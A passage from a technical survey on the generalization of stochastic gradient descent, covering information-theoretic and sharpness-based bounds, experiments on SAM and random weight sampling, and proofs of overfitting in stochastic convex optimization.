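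The problem arises partly because the sum counts every step separately. If one batch moves the weights to the left and the next moves them back, the final weights don't change, but both steps add to the bound. Neu and colleagues' bound for arbitrary learning algorithms avoids this because it depends only on how much the final weights vary between training sets. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the information term from around 1 to around 0.01. The new term hardly changed with batch size, so it no longer changed in the wrong direction, but it didn't capture the benefit of small batches either.

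### How Peng and colleagues construct their bound

As mentioned above, Peng and colleagues get a tighter bound by shifting the real path in a way that can depend on everything in the run, and then adding Gaussian noise. They call the shifted path the omniscient trajectory. If all runs start from the same weights and W + G is the shifted endpoint, a simplified version of the bound is

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n\sigma^2T}\,\mathbb E\left\|W-\mathbb E[W]+G\right\|^2}+\text{penalty}$$

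The square-root term measures how widely the shifted endpoints scatter around the average weights 𝔼[W]. The penalty is the amount by which the shift and the noise raise the training loss, minus the amount by which they raise the population loss. A shift towards the average reduces the scatter but may increase the penalty, particularly if it moves the weights in a sharp direction.

Peng and colleagues therefore shift the weights further in flat directions. Apart from a correction involving gradients, the share of the distance to the average that they cover in a direction with curvature κ is

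$$\frac{2\lambda C}{2\lambda C+\kappa}$$

C depends on the sharpness, the range of the loss and the number of examples, and the researcher chooses λ. If 2λC is 5, for example, the shift covers 99.8% of the distance where the curvature is 0.01 but about 5% where it is 100.

Choosing the shift separately for each run also makes the bound easier to estimate. The alternative, one noise covariance for all runs, has about d² entries for a network with d weights. If researchers fit that many numbers to a handful of trained networks, the covariance may suit those networks much better than new ones, which would make the estimated bound too low.

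For each setting of hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size, they trained six ResNet-18 networks from the same starting weights, each on a different sixth of the training set. When a network's bound required the average weights, they used the average of the other five networks' weights. They estimated population gradients on validation data and the true generalization gap on a separate test set.

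With λ = 10⁹, the bound was only a few percent larger than the measured gap. It also tracked the gap as Peng and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, the amount of training data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay. They use the same construction to prove a convergence rate for gradient descent on convex problems.

### Why such a tight bound may explain little

At λ = 10⁹, the formula for the shift moves every network almost exactly to the average weights, even in sharp directions. The average weights don't depend on any particular training set, so this is the tautology Haghifam and colleagues warned about, in which a fixed vector replaces the trained weights. The penalty then equals the generalization gap, apart from the effect of the added noise.

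The measurements agree with this. At large λ, the information term was around 10⁻⁸, and the penalty made up almost the entire bound. In an MNIST experiment that counted the loss only on correctly classified images, the bound tracked a negative gap. The bound's accuracy at λ = 10⁹ is therefore not evidence that flatness explains the gap. At smaller λ, the networks are further from their average in sharp directions, so the penalty need not equal the gap.

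Peng and colleagues see the penalty's heavy reliance on population gradients as the main limitation of their bound. We can evaluate the bound only with held-out data.

The information term also still changes in the wrong direction as the learning rate increases. A larger learning rate leads to flatter solutions but makes the final weights vary more between runs, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this variation outweighs the benefit of flatness. Batch size had little effect on the variation. The information term is so small that its trend hardly affects the total.

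Peng and colleagues also estimated the older bounds using held-out data. The penalty in those bounds depends on the Hessian trace of the training loss minus that of the population loss. The population trace was orders of magnitude larger, so a solution that is flat on the training set can be much sharper on unseen images. The estimated penalty was therefore negative, and choosing the best noise level gave a bound of minus infinity. This is impossible, and they attribute it to the quadratic approximation failing at large noise levels. When they used the absolute value of the penalty instead, the bounds became looser than before. The sharpness part also changed in the wrong direction with batch size when batches were large or learning rates small.

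### Correlations across thousands of networks

Another way to test these quantities is to train many networks and check whether those with lower sharpness or gradient variance generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large study of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and dropout, and tried all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not explain differences in the generalization gap. Including repeated runs and runs on a second data set, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures.

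The score for each measure is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and a score of 0 is no better than chance. The table gives the score over all pairs and average scores for networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | Batch size | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout | All pairs |
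|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness with noise scaled to the weights | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.484 |
| Sharpness bound with unscaled noise | 0.542 | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.400 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.311 |
| Gradient variance after one pass | 0.071 | 0.376 | −0.517 | 0.378 | 0.070 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.262 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.537 |

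Sharpness scaled to the weights did best, ranking about 74% of all pairs correctly. Both sharpness measures use the worst perturbation of a given size instead of an average over random noise. The spectral-norm bound, which is similar to one by Bartlett and colleagues, was usually larger for networks that generalized better.

Gradient variance at the end of training correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings, which Jiang and colleagues thought no one had observed before. But the variance after one pass through the data had almost no overall correlation with the gap. This second result matters for the bound of Neu and colleagues, which adds up the variance over the whole training path. The first pass is also the only part of training in which V_t is a true variance.

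An overall score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their experiments, it would score 0.362 over all pairs of networks, higher than gradient variance at the end of training. But when one setting changes at a time, its average score would be 0.11, compared with 0.292 for gradient variance.

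### What an average can hide

Even a high average over separate settings can hide a serious failure. Suppose a measure correctly predicts the effect of nine changes but always gets the tenth wrong. It ranks 90% of pairs correctly and scores 0.8. But if the tenth change is a smaller batch size, the measure can't explain why small batches improve generalization. Wang and Mao's bound has a similar weakness. It tracked the generalization gap when they changed the width or the label noise, but it rose when Peng and colleagues reduced the batch size.

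Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged each measure by its worst result. They compared networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN that differed in only one respect, such as having three layers instead of two. For each change, they trained ten networks of each version and checked how often the measure predicted which version would generalize better. They discarded changes whose effect was too small to distinguish from random variation.

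After about 1.6 million comparisons, all 24 measures failed this test. For every measure, there was at least one change for which its prediction was wrong every time. The results varied with the type of change:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap, but some norm-based bounds grew with more data in small networks.
- **Depth.** Most measures did badly. One PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness worked well when depth increased from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10.
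- **Width.** All measures had changes on which they were almost always wrong. But width had so little effect on generalization that only 328 of 4,000 possible comparisons between settings remained after the noise filter.

Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a measure to work for every conceivable change would be too strict. For example, the norm of a linear classifier's weights can appear in a valid bound on its error. If we double all the weights after training, the norm doubles but the predictions stay the same. The norm was informative only because of how training set the weights' scale. A theory therefore needs to specify the changes it covers, and we should test it on each of them.

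### Sharpness in larger models

The early studies used fairly small convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness mainly on transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness didn't reliably identify the best models on ordinary test images. On different kinds of images, such as sketches, the sharper models tended to do better. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04, even though their error rates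 on one task ranged from 45% to 95%.

Some of these networks were not close to zero training error, which could have affected the sharpness measurements. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. When they combined these groups, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers, the correlation was as low as −0.68.

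They used diagonal linear networks to show why no single measure of sharpness may suit all data. With noise scaled in a particular way, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the predictor's coefficients, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average-case sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5. The sparse solution therefore has lower average-case sharpness, and the solution that spreads its weight evenly has lower worst-case sharpness. Which measure predicts test error better depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse, so the explanation must again include the data. Even the measure that suited sparse data had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss over 200 trained networks.

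In the CIFAR-10 experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error, and larger learning rates led to flatter solutions. Large learning rates often help when training a ResNet from scratch, but they can damage the useful features of a pretrained model such as CLIP. The learning rate may therefore be causing the changes in test error in both cases, while sharpness only changes alongside it. To find out, researchers have to change sharpness directly and see whether test error changes too.

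## What happens to test error when sharpness, gradient variance or the optimizer is changed?

If low sharpness or low gradient variance causes good generalization, lowering either one should reduce test error. Researchers have tested this by modifying SGD. They have also tested how much the optimizer matters by replacing SGD with very different methods, such as drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data.

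### Clipping gradients

Wang and Mao observed that gradient variance rises when a network begins to memorize noisy labels. To prevent this, they compared the length of each batch gradient with that of the gradient K steps earlier. If the length had grown, they shortened the current gradient to a fixed fraction of the earlier length.

In an experiment on MNIST, 20% of the training and test labels were replaced with random ones, so even a network that recognized every digit would score only about 82% on the test set. With clipping, test accuracy stayed at about 80%. Without clipping, the networks memorized the random training labels and did much worse on test images than on training images.

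But clipping also shortens the steps, so the weights move less. The network may have stopped learning before it fit the noisy labels, as it would with early stopping. To show that lower variance was responsible, we would need to compare against a run in which the weights move equally far but the variance stays high. Lan and colleagues' bootstrap penalties have a similar problem, because in their image experiment the penalty acted on the length of the gradient.

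### Training for low sharpness

Wang and Mao's other method, Gaussian model perturbation, lowers the average loss at randomly perturbed copies of the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the worst nearby point instead:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so SAM moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Zheng and colleagues developed a nearly identical method, adversarial model perturbation (AMP), at about the same time.

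The table gives test accuracies in percent for VGG16. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 96.86 | 93.68 | 72.16 |
| Dropout | 97.04 | 93.78 | 72.28 |
| MixUp | 96.91 | 94.52 | 73.19 |
| AMP | 97.27 | 94.35 | 74.40 |
| Gaussian perturbation, 3 copies | 97.18 | 94.33 | 74.45 |
| Gaussian perturbation, 10 copies | 97.09 | 94.45 | 75.09 |

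On each data set, the best result from either flatness method had 10% to 13% fewer errors than ordinary SGD. MixUp, which doesn't perturb the weights, did slightly better than either flatness method on CIFAR-10. The experiments don't show that low sharpness itself caused the gains, since a method that lowers sharpness may also change the solution in other ways.

### A task with two equally flat solutions

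*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tested this on a task simple enough to analyse by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, and the loss is the squared error. In the experiments, d was 30, and the networks trained on 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

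When a network f fits every example exactly, the trace of the Hessian is

$$\operatorname{tr}H=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$$

Suppose only one hidden neuron is active on an example, with output h and outgoing weight ±1/h, so the network predicts ±1. The gradient for the outgoing weight has length h, and the gradient for the incoming weights and bias has length √(d+1)/h. The sum of the squared lengths is smallest when h² = √(d+1), where it equals 2√(d+1). Wen and colleagues prove that no exact fit can do better, even with more active neurons. The lowest possible trace is therefore 4√(d+1), or 22.3 for d = 30.

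Two very different networks reach this minimum. One has four neurons, each active for one combination of signs of the first two numbers. For example, the neuron relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only when both numbers are +1. With suitable outgoing weights, this network is right on every input.

The other network memorizes, using one neuron for each training example $x_i$:

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_i\cdot x-d+1)$$

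The product x_i·x equals d if x = x_i and is at most d − 2 otherwise, so each neuron is active only on its own example. On inputs outside the training set, the network outputs zero, which counts as an error, so it is wrong on all but 100 of the billion inputs. Once its neurons are rescaled, it has exactly the same trace as the first network. Its long weight vectors don't add to the trace, which depends only on the neurons' outputs on training examples and on their outgoing weights.

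The memorizing network's loss is high on new inputs, but measuring its sharpness there wouldn't reveal the problem either. No neuron is active on those inputs, so small changes to the weights don't affect the loss, and it is flat there just as it is on the training data.

### Small changes in architecture change the result

Whether flatness rules out memorization depends on details of the hidden layer. Without biases, a neuron that is inactive on x is active on −x unless its weights are at right angles to x. Each neuron is therefore active on about half of all inputs and can't respond to only one example. For such networks, Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest of those that fit the training data exactly all have an expected squared error at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. By comparison, a network in the kernel regime needs on the order of d² examples to learn the task.

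They also studied two simplified forms of normalization, which rescale the outputs of the hidden layer. Batch normalization divides each neuron's output by its root mean square over the training set. A neuron that is active on only one example in 100 then has an output of 10 on that example, while one that is active by the same amount on a quarter of the examples has an output of 2 on each of them. Larger outputs make the loss more sensitive to the weights, so the memorizing network is now five times as sharp as the four-neuron network.

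Layer normalization divides the vector of hidden outputs by its length, so the gradient for the outgoing weights always has length 1. If only one neuron is active, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its normalized output, so they contribute nothing to the trace. Both networks are again equally flat.

To see which solution training finds, Wen and colleagues used SAM with batches of one example. At an exact fit, the squared error on one example curves in only one direction, so the curvature in the worst direction equals the trace. For small learning rates and a small ρ, this version of SAM therefore favours exact fits with a low trace.

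| Hidden layer | Trace, four-neuron network | Trace, memorizing network | Network found by SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 21.9 | impossible to build | generalizes |
| Biases | 22.3 | 22.3 | fails |
| Biases and batch normalization | about 8 | 40 | generalizes |
| Biases and layer normalization | 2 | 2 | generalizes |

Reducing sharpness can make generalization worse. In the second row, SAM reached a much lower sharpness than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test error was much higher. Its test performance began to deteriorate after about 4,000 passes through the data. The same happened with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

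In the last row, sharpness can't explain the success, because the memorizing network is just as flat. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the norm of the first-layer weights fixed at 10, to check whether SAM had lowered sharpness merely by increasing that norm, which normalization allows. The network still generalized almost perfectly. They don't know what led training to the solution that generalizes.

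With batch normalization, the theorem requires a training set in which every combination of the first two inputs appears with the same set of values for the other inputs. SAM succeeded without this condition and found an interpretable solution. In one of the largest neurons, the weights on the first two inputs were about 18.6 and −18.6, while the vector of the other 28 weights had length 0.02.

These examples show that a bound based on sharpness can be valid for networks with biases only if it also contains some quantity that is large for the memorizing network. In Wang and Mao's closed form, that quantity would have to come from the training path, through the gradient variance, the learning rate or the number of steps. The claim about training dynamics must then cover the path as well as the flatness of the final solution.

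### Bad solutions close to SGD's path

SGD might generalize because solutions that fit the training set but do badly on new data are rare or far from where training starts. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, found such solutions by "poisoning" the loss. They trained on the usual loss plus a term that is low when the network misclassifies a second set of examples from the same distribution.

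On SVHN, test accuracy was 97.1% after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training. Both networks had the same architecture, starting weights and hyperparameters apart from the poisoning, and both classified every training image correctly. In a smaller experiment with points arranged in spirals, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from weights along SGD's path and found a bad solution close to every one of them.

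Solutions that generalize badly therefore exist and are within reach, so SGD's good generalization needs another explanation. But the poisoned loss uses extra data to steer training towards these solutions, so finding one this way doesn't show how common they are.

Huang and colleagues argue that bad solutions occupy much less volume in the space of weights than good ones. They estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each solution by measuring how far it extended in 3,000 random directions. On SVHN, the regions around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times larger. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 network, a region 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume.

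This comparison only covers the regions around solutions that Huang and colleagues found, and there could be far more bad regions than good ones. The volume also changes if we rescale the layers without changing the network's outputs, and they acknowledge that they don't know the right way to define the volume.

They also compared 13 optimizers on a convolutional network, two of which didn't use gradients. The results differed, but every network generalized far better than a linear model that used pixel values and their products. SGD's results on CIFAR-10 also depended heavily on the architecture. The linear model trained with SGD reached perfect training accuracy but only 49% test accuracy, while a neural network with a similar number of weights, also trained with SGD, reached 92% test accuracy.

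### Removing the noise from SGD

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether the noise from random batches is necessary for generalization. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed every update on all 50,000 images. With default settings, the network reached a sharp solution and did poorly on both training and test data. But with more steps, aggressive gradient clipping and an added penalty, its test accuracy was 95.68%, comparable to a well-tuned SGD baseline.

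Random data augmentation still added some noise in this experiment. Accuracy exceeded 95% even without it, when nothing in the updates was random.

This shows that batch noise is not necessary for good generalization on CIFAR-10. But the penalty was designed to replace the effect of the noise, so the result doesn't show that every method of fitting the data would generalize well. The penalty was based on one that Smith and colleagues had derived for SGD, which favours weights with small gradients on each batch. Geiping and colleagues describe the noise as an intermediate factor whose effect other methods can reproduce. A theory of full-batch training would still need to explain why that effect leads to good solutions.

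### Why random weights might generalize

Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further and removed the optimizer. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), they proposed the volume hypothesis, that weights that fit the training data and generalize occupy much more volume than weights that fit but don't generalize. If so, a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data would usually generalize.

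A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a share p of all weight settings gives the true label on every input. These settings fit any training set with true labels. A setting with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Among the settings that fit, the average ratio of bad ones to perfect ones is therefore at most

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}$$

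This becomes small once ε is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/n, which can be low even when perfect settings are extremely rare. If their share p is one in 2^1000 and there are n = 50,000 examples, ln(1/p)/n is only about 1.4%. The argument also depends on the data, as it should. If the labels are random, no setting can predict them on new inputs, so p is zero.

Madhow and Wang prove their theorem about random interpolating networks with an argument of this kind. Suppose a small network with ten neurons per layer computes the true labels, and we place it inside a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The large network has a million weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers, but only about 10,000 of them feed the ten useful neurons. The other neurons can compute anything as long as the weights from them to the useful neurons are close to zero. Because the weights are continuous, the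 proof must also show that small changes to the useful weights don't change the small network's output much.

The guarantee still requires a lot of data. If both networks have three layers, the product of the widths and depths in Madhow and Wang's bound is 90,000, so we would need more than 90,000 examples even before including constants and logarithms. This is far fewer than the large network's two million hidden weights.

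The result also extends to data in which some labels are wrong. The proof adds a few neurons to the small network to produce a narrow spike at each wrong label, leaving its other predictions almost unchanged. If a share q of the labels is wrong and the data set is large enough, the error is at most of order Wq, where W is the width of the large network. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under one label in 1,000 is wrong.

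### Random guessing on small data sets

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis with "guess and check". They drew every weight of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all training examples correctly. They used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. The number of attempts needed rises quickly with the number of examples, since guessing 32 binary labels at random succeeds about once in four billion attempts.

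These networks could fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. But randomly drawn networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD when both had a similar training loss, which Chiang and colleagues computed after rescaling the weights. In the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that SGD would do much better if the losses weren't matched, because most random solutions have a higher loss. They also tried searches without gradients on larger data sets and found similar test accuracy, but acknowledge that this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

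Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Weights between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs, so once SGD has classified every training example correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops. Random guessing doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class the network predicts.

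Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks for each method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random guessing. With a standard scale for the starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random guessing stayed about the same. When they started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the training data, SGD improved almost all of them.

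Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalized better with SGD, but width made little difference with random guessing. Depth had a similar effect with both methods, and deeper networks usually did worse or no better. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least on such small data sets.

Even so, 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from guessing the labels of new images. Most of the random networks learned something useful from 16 examples without an optimizer biased toward solutions that generalize.

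### Does SGD reach the same functions as random sampling?

Two methods could have the same average accuracy but find different solutions, so Mingard and colleagues compared how often each method finds a particular function, meaning a particular assignment of labels to inputs, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). According to the forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, they found that SGD is more likely to find functions that occupy a larger volume of weight space.

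Some functions occupy far more volume in parameter space than others. For example, if a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its two weights and bias are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it outputs 1 on all four possible inputs with probability 13/48. The probability that it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 is 1/48. If SGD found functions with these probabilities, it would find the first function 13 times as often as the second, unless the training data ruled one of them out.

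Random sampling would have taken too long on real images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinitely wide networks. The experiments also needed hundreds of thousands of training runs, which limited them to fairly small tasks. And a strong correlation between SGD and random sampling doesn't imply equal test accuracy, since SGD could find most functions about as often as their volume predicts and still favour those that generalize better.

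### What happens with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) extended the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 training examples. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, instead of guessing weights until a network fitted the data.

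They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. If the current combination of accuracies has an estimated count g and the proposed one has g′, the walk accepts the change with probability min(1, g/g′). Each visit to a combination raises its estimated count, which makes further visits less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. For the largest network, each walk took nearly a billion steps.

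The next table gives test accuracies in percent for their base network. The first column of results shows the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data.

| Data set | Training examples | Random fit | Full-batch training | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
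| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch training over random sampling fell from 30 points to 13.5. Most of the other networks showed a similar decline, but a deeper network's advantage on MNIST fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 at 300 examples and then rose to 12.6 at 600.

Whether the optimizer matters less with more data depends partly on how we measure its advantage. With 30 training examples, the random fit on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training. With 600, it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

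Pakman and colleagues propose that differences in data set size explain why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger data sets and a sampling method from physics. In many of the models Yang and colleagues tested, typical weights with a low training loss generalized as well as SGD's solutions or better. But in one case, the typical weights lost their advantage over SGD when the network was wide enough.

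Pakman and colleagues used Adam for gradient-based training, which adapts the step size for each weight, so they did not directly test plain SGD. Full-batch training did better than small-batch training in 16 of their 18 comparisons, so batch noise can't explain the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling.

Theoretical results are mixed too. For matrix factorization, where a model learns a matrix as a product of several others, theorists have proved that random sampling generalizes worse as width increases and can do worse than gradient descent. Greater depth improves its generalization, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in their networks.

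### How much is due to the architecture?

On one view, generalization comes mostly from the architecture. If most of the weights that fit natural data generalize, SGD only has to find a typical solution. The missing claim about training dynamics would then be much easier to establish, because we wouldn't need to prove that training lowers some particular quantity. We would still have to show that SGD doesn't favour the rare bad solutions, some of which lie close to its path.

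Peleg and Hein's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this view. With the same architecture and training images, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random sampling. Wider networks also improved only with SGD. Random sampling was still behind by 5 to 14 points in Pakman and colleagues' largest experiments, which weakens supporters' possible reply that Peleg and Hein's data sets were tiny and that volume matters more with more data.

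The opposing view is that the data allow many bad solutions and the optimizer selects good ones. This view fits the results from the poisoned networks, and it explains how the learning rate and starting weights can change test error within one architecture. It explains less clearly why so many different optimizers succeed, or why random networks do well above chance without any selection beyond fitting the data. Explaining the large difference between SGD's results on linear models and on neural networks also requires considering the architecture.

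Weaker versions of the two views are compatible. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes them as complementary, because the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimizer selects one of them. Its experiments keep the architecture fixed because it is difficult to compare architectures in a controlled way.

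It may not be possible to separate the optimizer's effect on generalization from the architecture's. In Wen and colleagues' task, SAM generalized without biases, failed when they added biases, and succeeded again when they also added normalization. With biases alone, gradient descent with weight decay did much better than SAM. Each optimizer's effect depended on the architecture, so we can't use a result from one network to predict how the same optimizer would do in another.

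## When does gradient descent overfit even on convex problems?

Gradient descent can overfit badly even when the loss on every example is convex, which means the training loss has no bad local minima. In the worst case, SGD reaches the best possible population loss after one pass through the data and loses nearly all of this improvement during the second pass. These results come from stochastic convex optimization, a setting simple enough that theorists can often prove upper and lower bounds of the same order.

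In this setting, the weights must stay in a bounded set, here a ball of radius 1. If a step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point in it. The loss on each example is convex and its slope is at most G, so moving the weights a distance d changes the loss by at most Gd. The loss may have kinks, as |w| does at zero. At a kink there are several valid gradients (any slope from −1 to 1 for |w|), and the algorithm may use any of them. The number of weights may exceed n, the number of examples. The excess loss is the population loss minus the lowest population loss in the ball.

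### Why one pass over the data works

During SGD's first pass through the data, the weights depend only on earlier examples, so the expected gradient on the next example is a gradient of the population loss. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) therefore treats one-pass SGD as a way to minimize the population loss directly.

The bound follows from tracking the squared distance between the weights and the best weights w* in the ball. If g_t is the gradient at step t, one step changes this squared distance by at most

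$$-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2G^2$$

By convexity, the expected value of g_t·(w_t − w*) is at least the excess loss at w_t. So when the excess loss is high, SGD tends to move closer to w*. It starts at zero, at most a distance of 1 away, and the squared distance can't become negative. Adding up n steps gives

$$\text{average excess loss}\le\frac{1}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

The average of the weights along the path does at least as well. With G = 1 and a learning rate of η = 1/√n, the excess loss is at most 1/√n for n examples, however many weights there are. For 10,000 examples, the learning rate and the bound are both 0.01. Nemirovski and Yudin showed in 1983 that no method can guarantee a better rate.

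The argument stops working as soon as SGD reuses an example, because the weights then already depend on it.

### Full-batch gradient descent can overfit

Full-batch gradient descent reuses every example from its second step on, but to overfit it must also reach a point with low training loss and high population loss. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) starts from an older example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each training example is a list of random bits z, and its loss is the sum of z(k)w(k)² over all positions k, where w(k) is the weight at position k. With 10 training examples, a given position is zero in all of them with probability 1/1,024, so about ten of 10,000 positions are zero in every example. Setting the weight at one of these positions to 1 and all other weights to 0 gives a training loss of zero and a population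 loss of 1/2. Gradient descent that starts from zero never reaches such a point, because zero is already a minimum.

Amir, Koren and Livni added terms to a similar loss that push the weights onto exactly those positions. After T steps, the worst-case excess loss is of order

$$\eta\sqrt T+\frac{1}{\eta T}$$

up to a maximum of order 1. With n steps and η = 1/√n, the settings that work for one-pass SGD, the first term is already 1. Full-batch gradient descent can match SGD's guarantee with much smaller steps, but for 10,000 examples this takes about 100 million steps at a learning rate of one millionth. Each step uses every example, so the total is a trillion single-example gradients, compared with 10,000 for SGD.

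This first construction required a number of weights exponential in n. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced the number to about n², and *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) reduced it to order n. The number can't go much lower, because uniform convergence prevents overfitting when there are far fewer weights than examples. Livni also showed that, with common settings, gradient descent has no better guarantee than a method that picks an arbitrary minimizer of the training loss.

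In these proofs, the loss function depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so another learning rate might succeed on the same problem. *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple Epochs* (Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2021) constructs a single problem on which full-batch gradient descent does worse than SGD at every learning rate and stopping time. Gradient descent's excess loss on this problem is at least of order n^(−5/12), up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.01 for SGD. The construction requires only the population loss to be convex, which is a weaker assumption than in the other proofs.

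### A second pass can undo the first

SGD has not used the whole training set until the end of its first pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that from the end of the second pass on, SGD's worst-case excess loss is also of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where T now counts the steps of all passes. Their upper bound has an extra term ηT/n, which is no larger than η√T for up to n passes.

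The table shows what this means for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

| Passes | Learning rate η | 1/(ηT) | η√T | Worst-case excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | does not apply | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.4 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At the learning rate that is best for one pass, a second pass raises the worst-case excess loss from about 0.01 to the maximum. A learning rate of 0.0006 is about the best choice for two passes, but the worst-case excess loss is still much higher than after one pass. SGD needs about 10,000 passes with tiny steps to bring it back to roughly 0.01.

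For two passes at η = 0.01, the proof gives a lower bound of only about 0.003 on the excess loss, which is too small to prove a jump at this sample size. But with η = 1/√n, this bound stays the same as n grows, while the excess loss after one pass tends to zero.

Reshuffling the data between passes doesn't help, because the lower bound holds for every order of the examples. It also holds when SGD draws examples at random with replacement, after on the order of n log n steps, when SGD has probably used every example at least once. For 10,000 examples, n log n is about 92,000 steps, or about nine passes.

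### How the loss leads SGD to a bad solution

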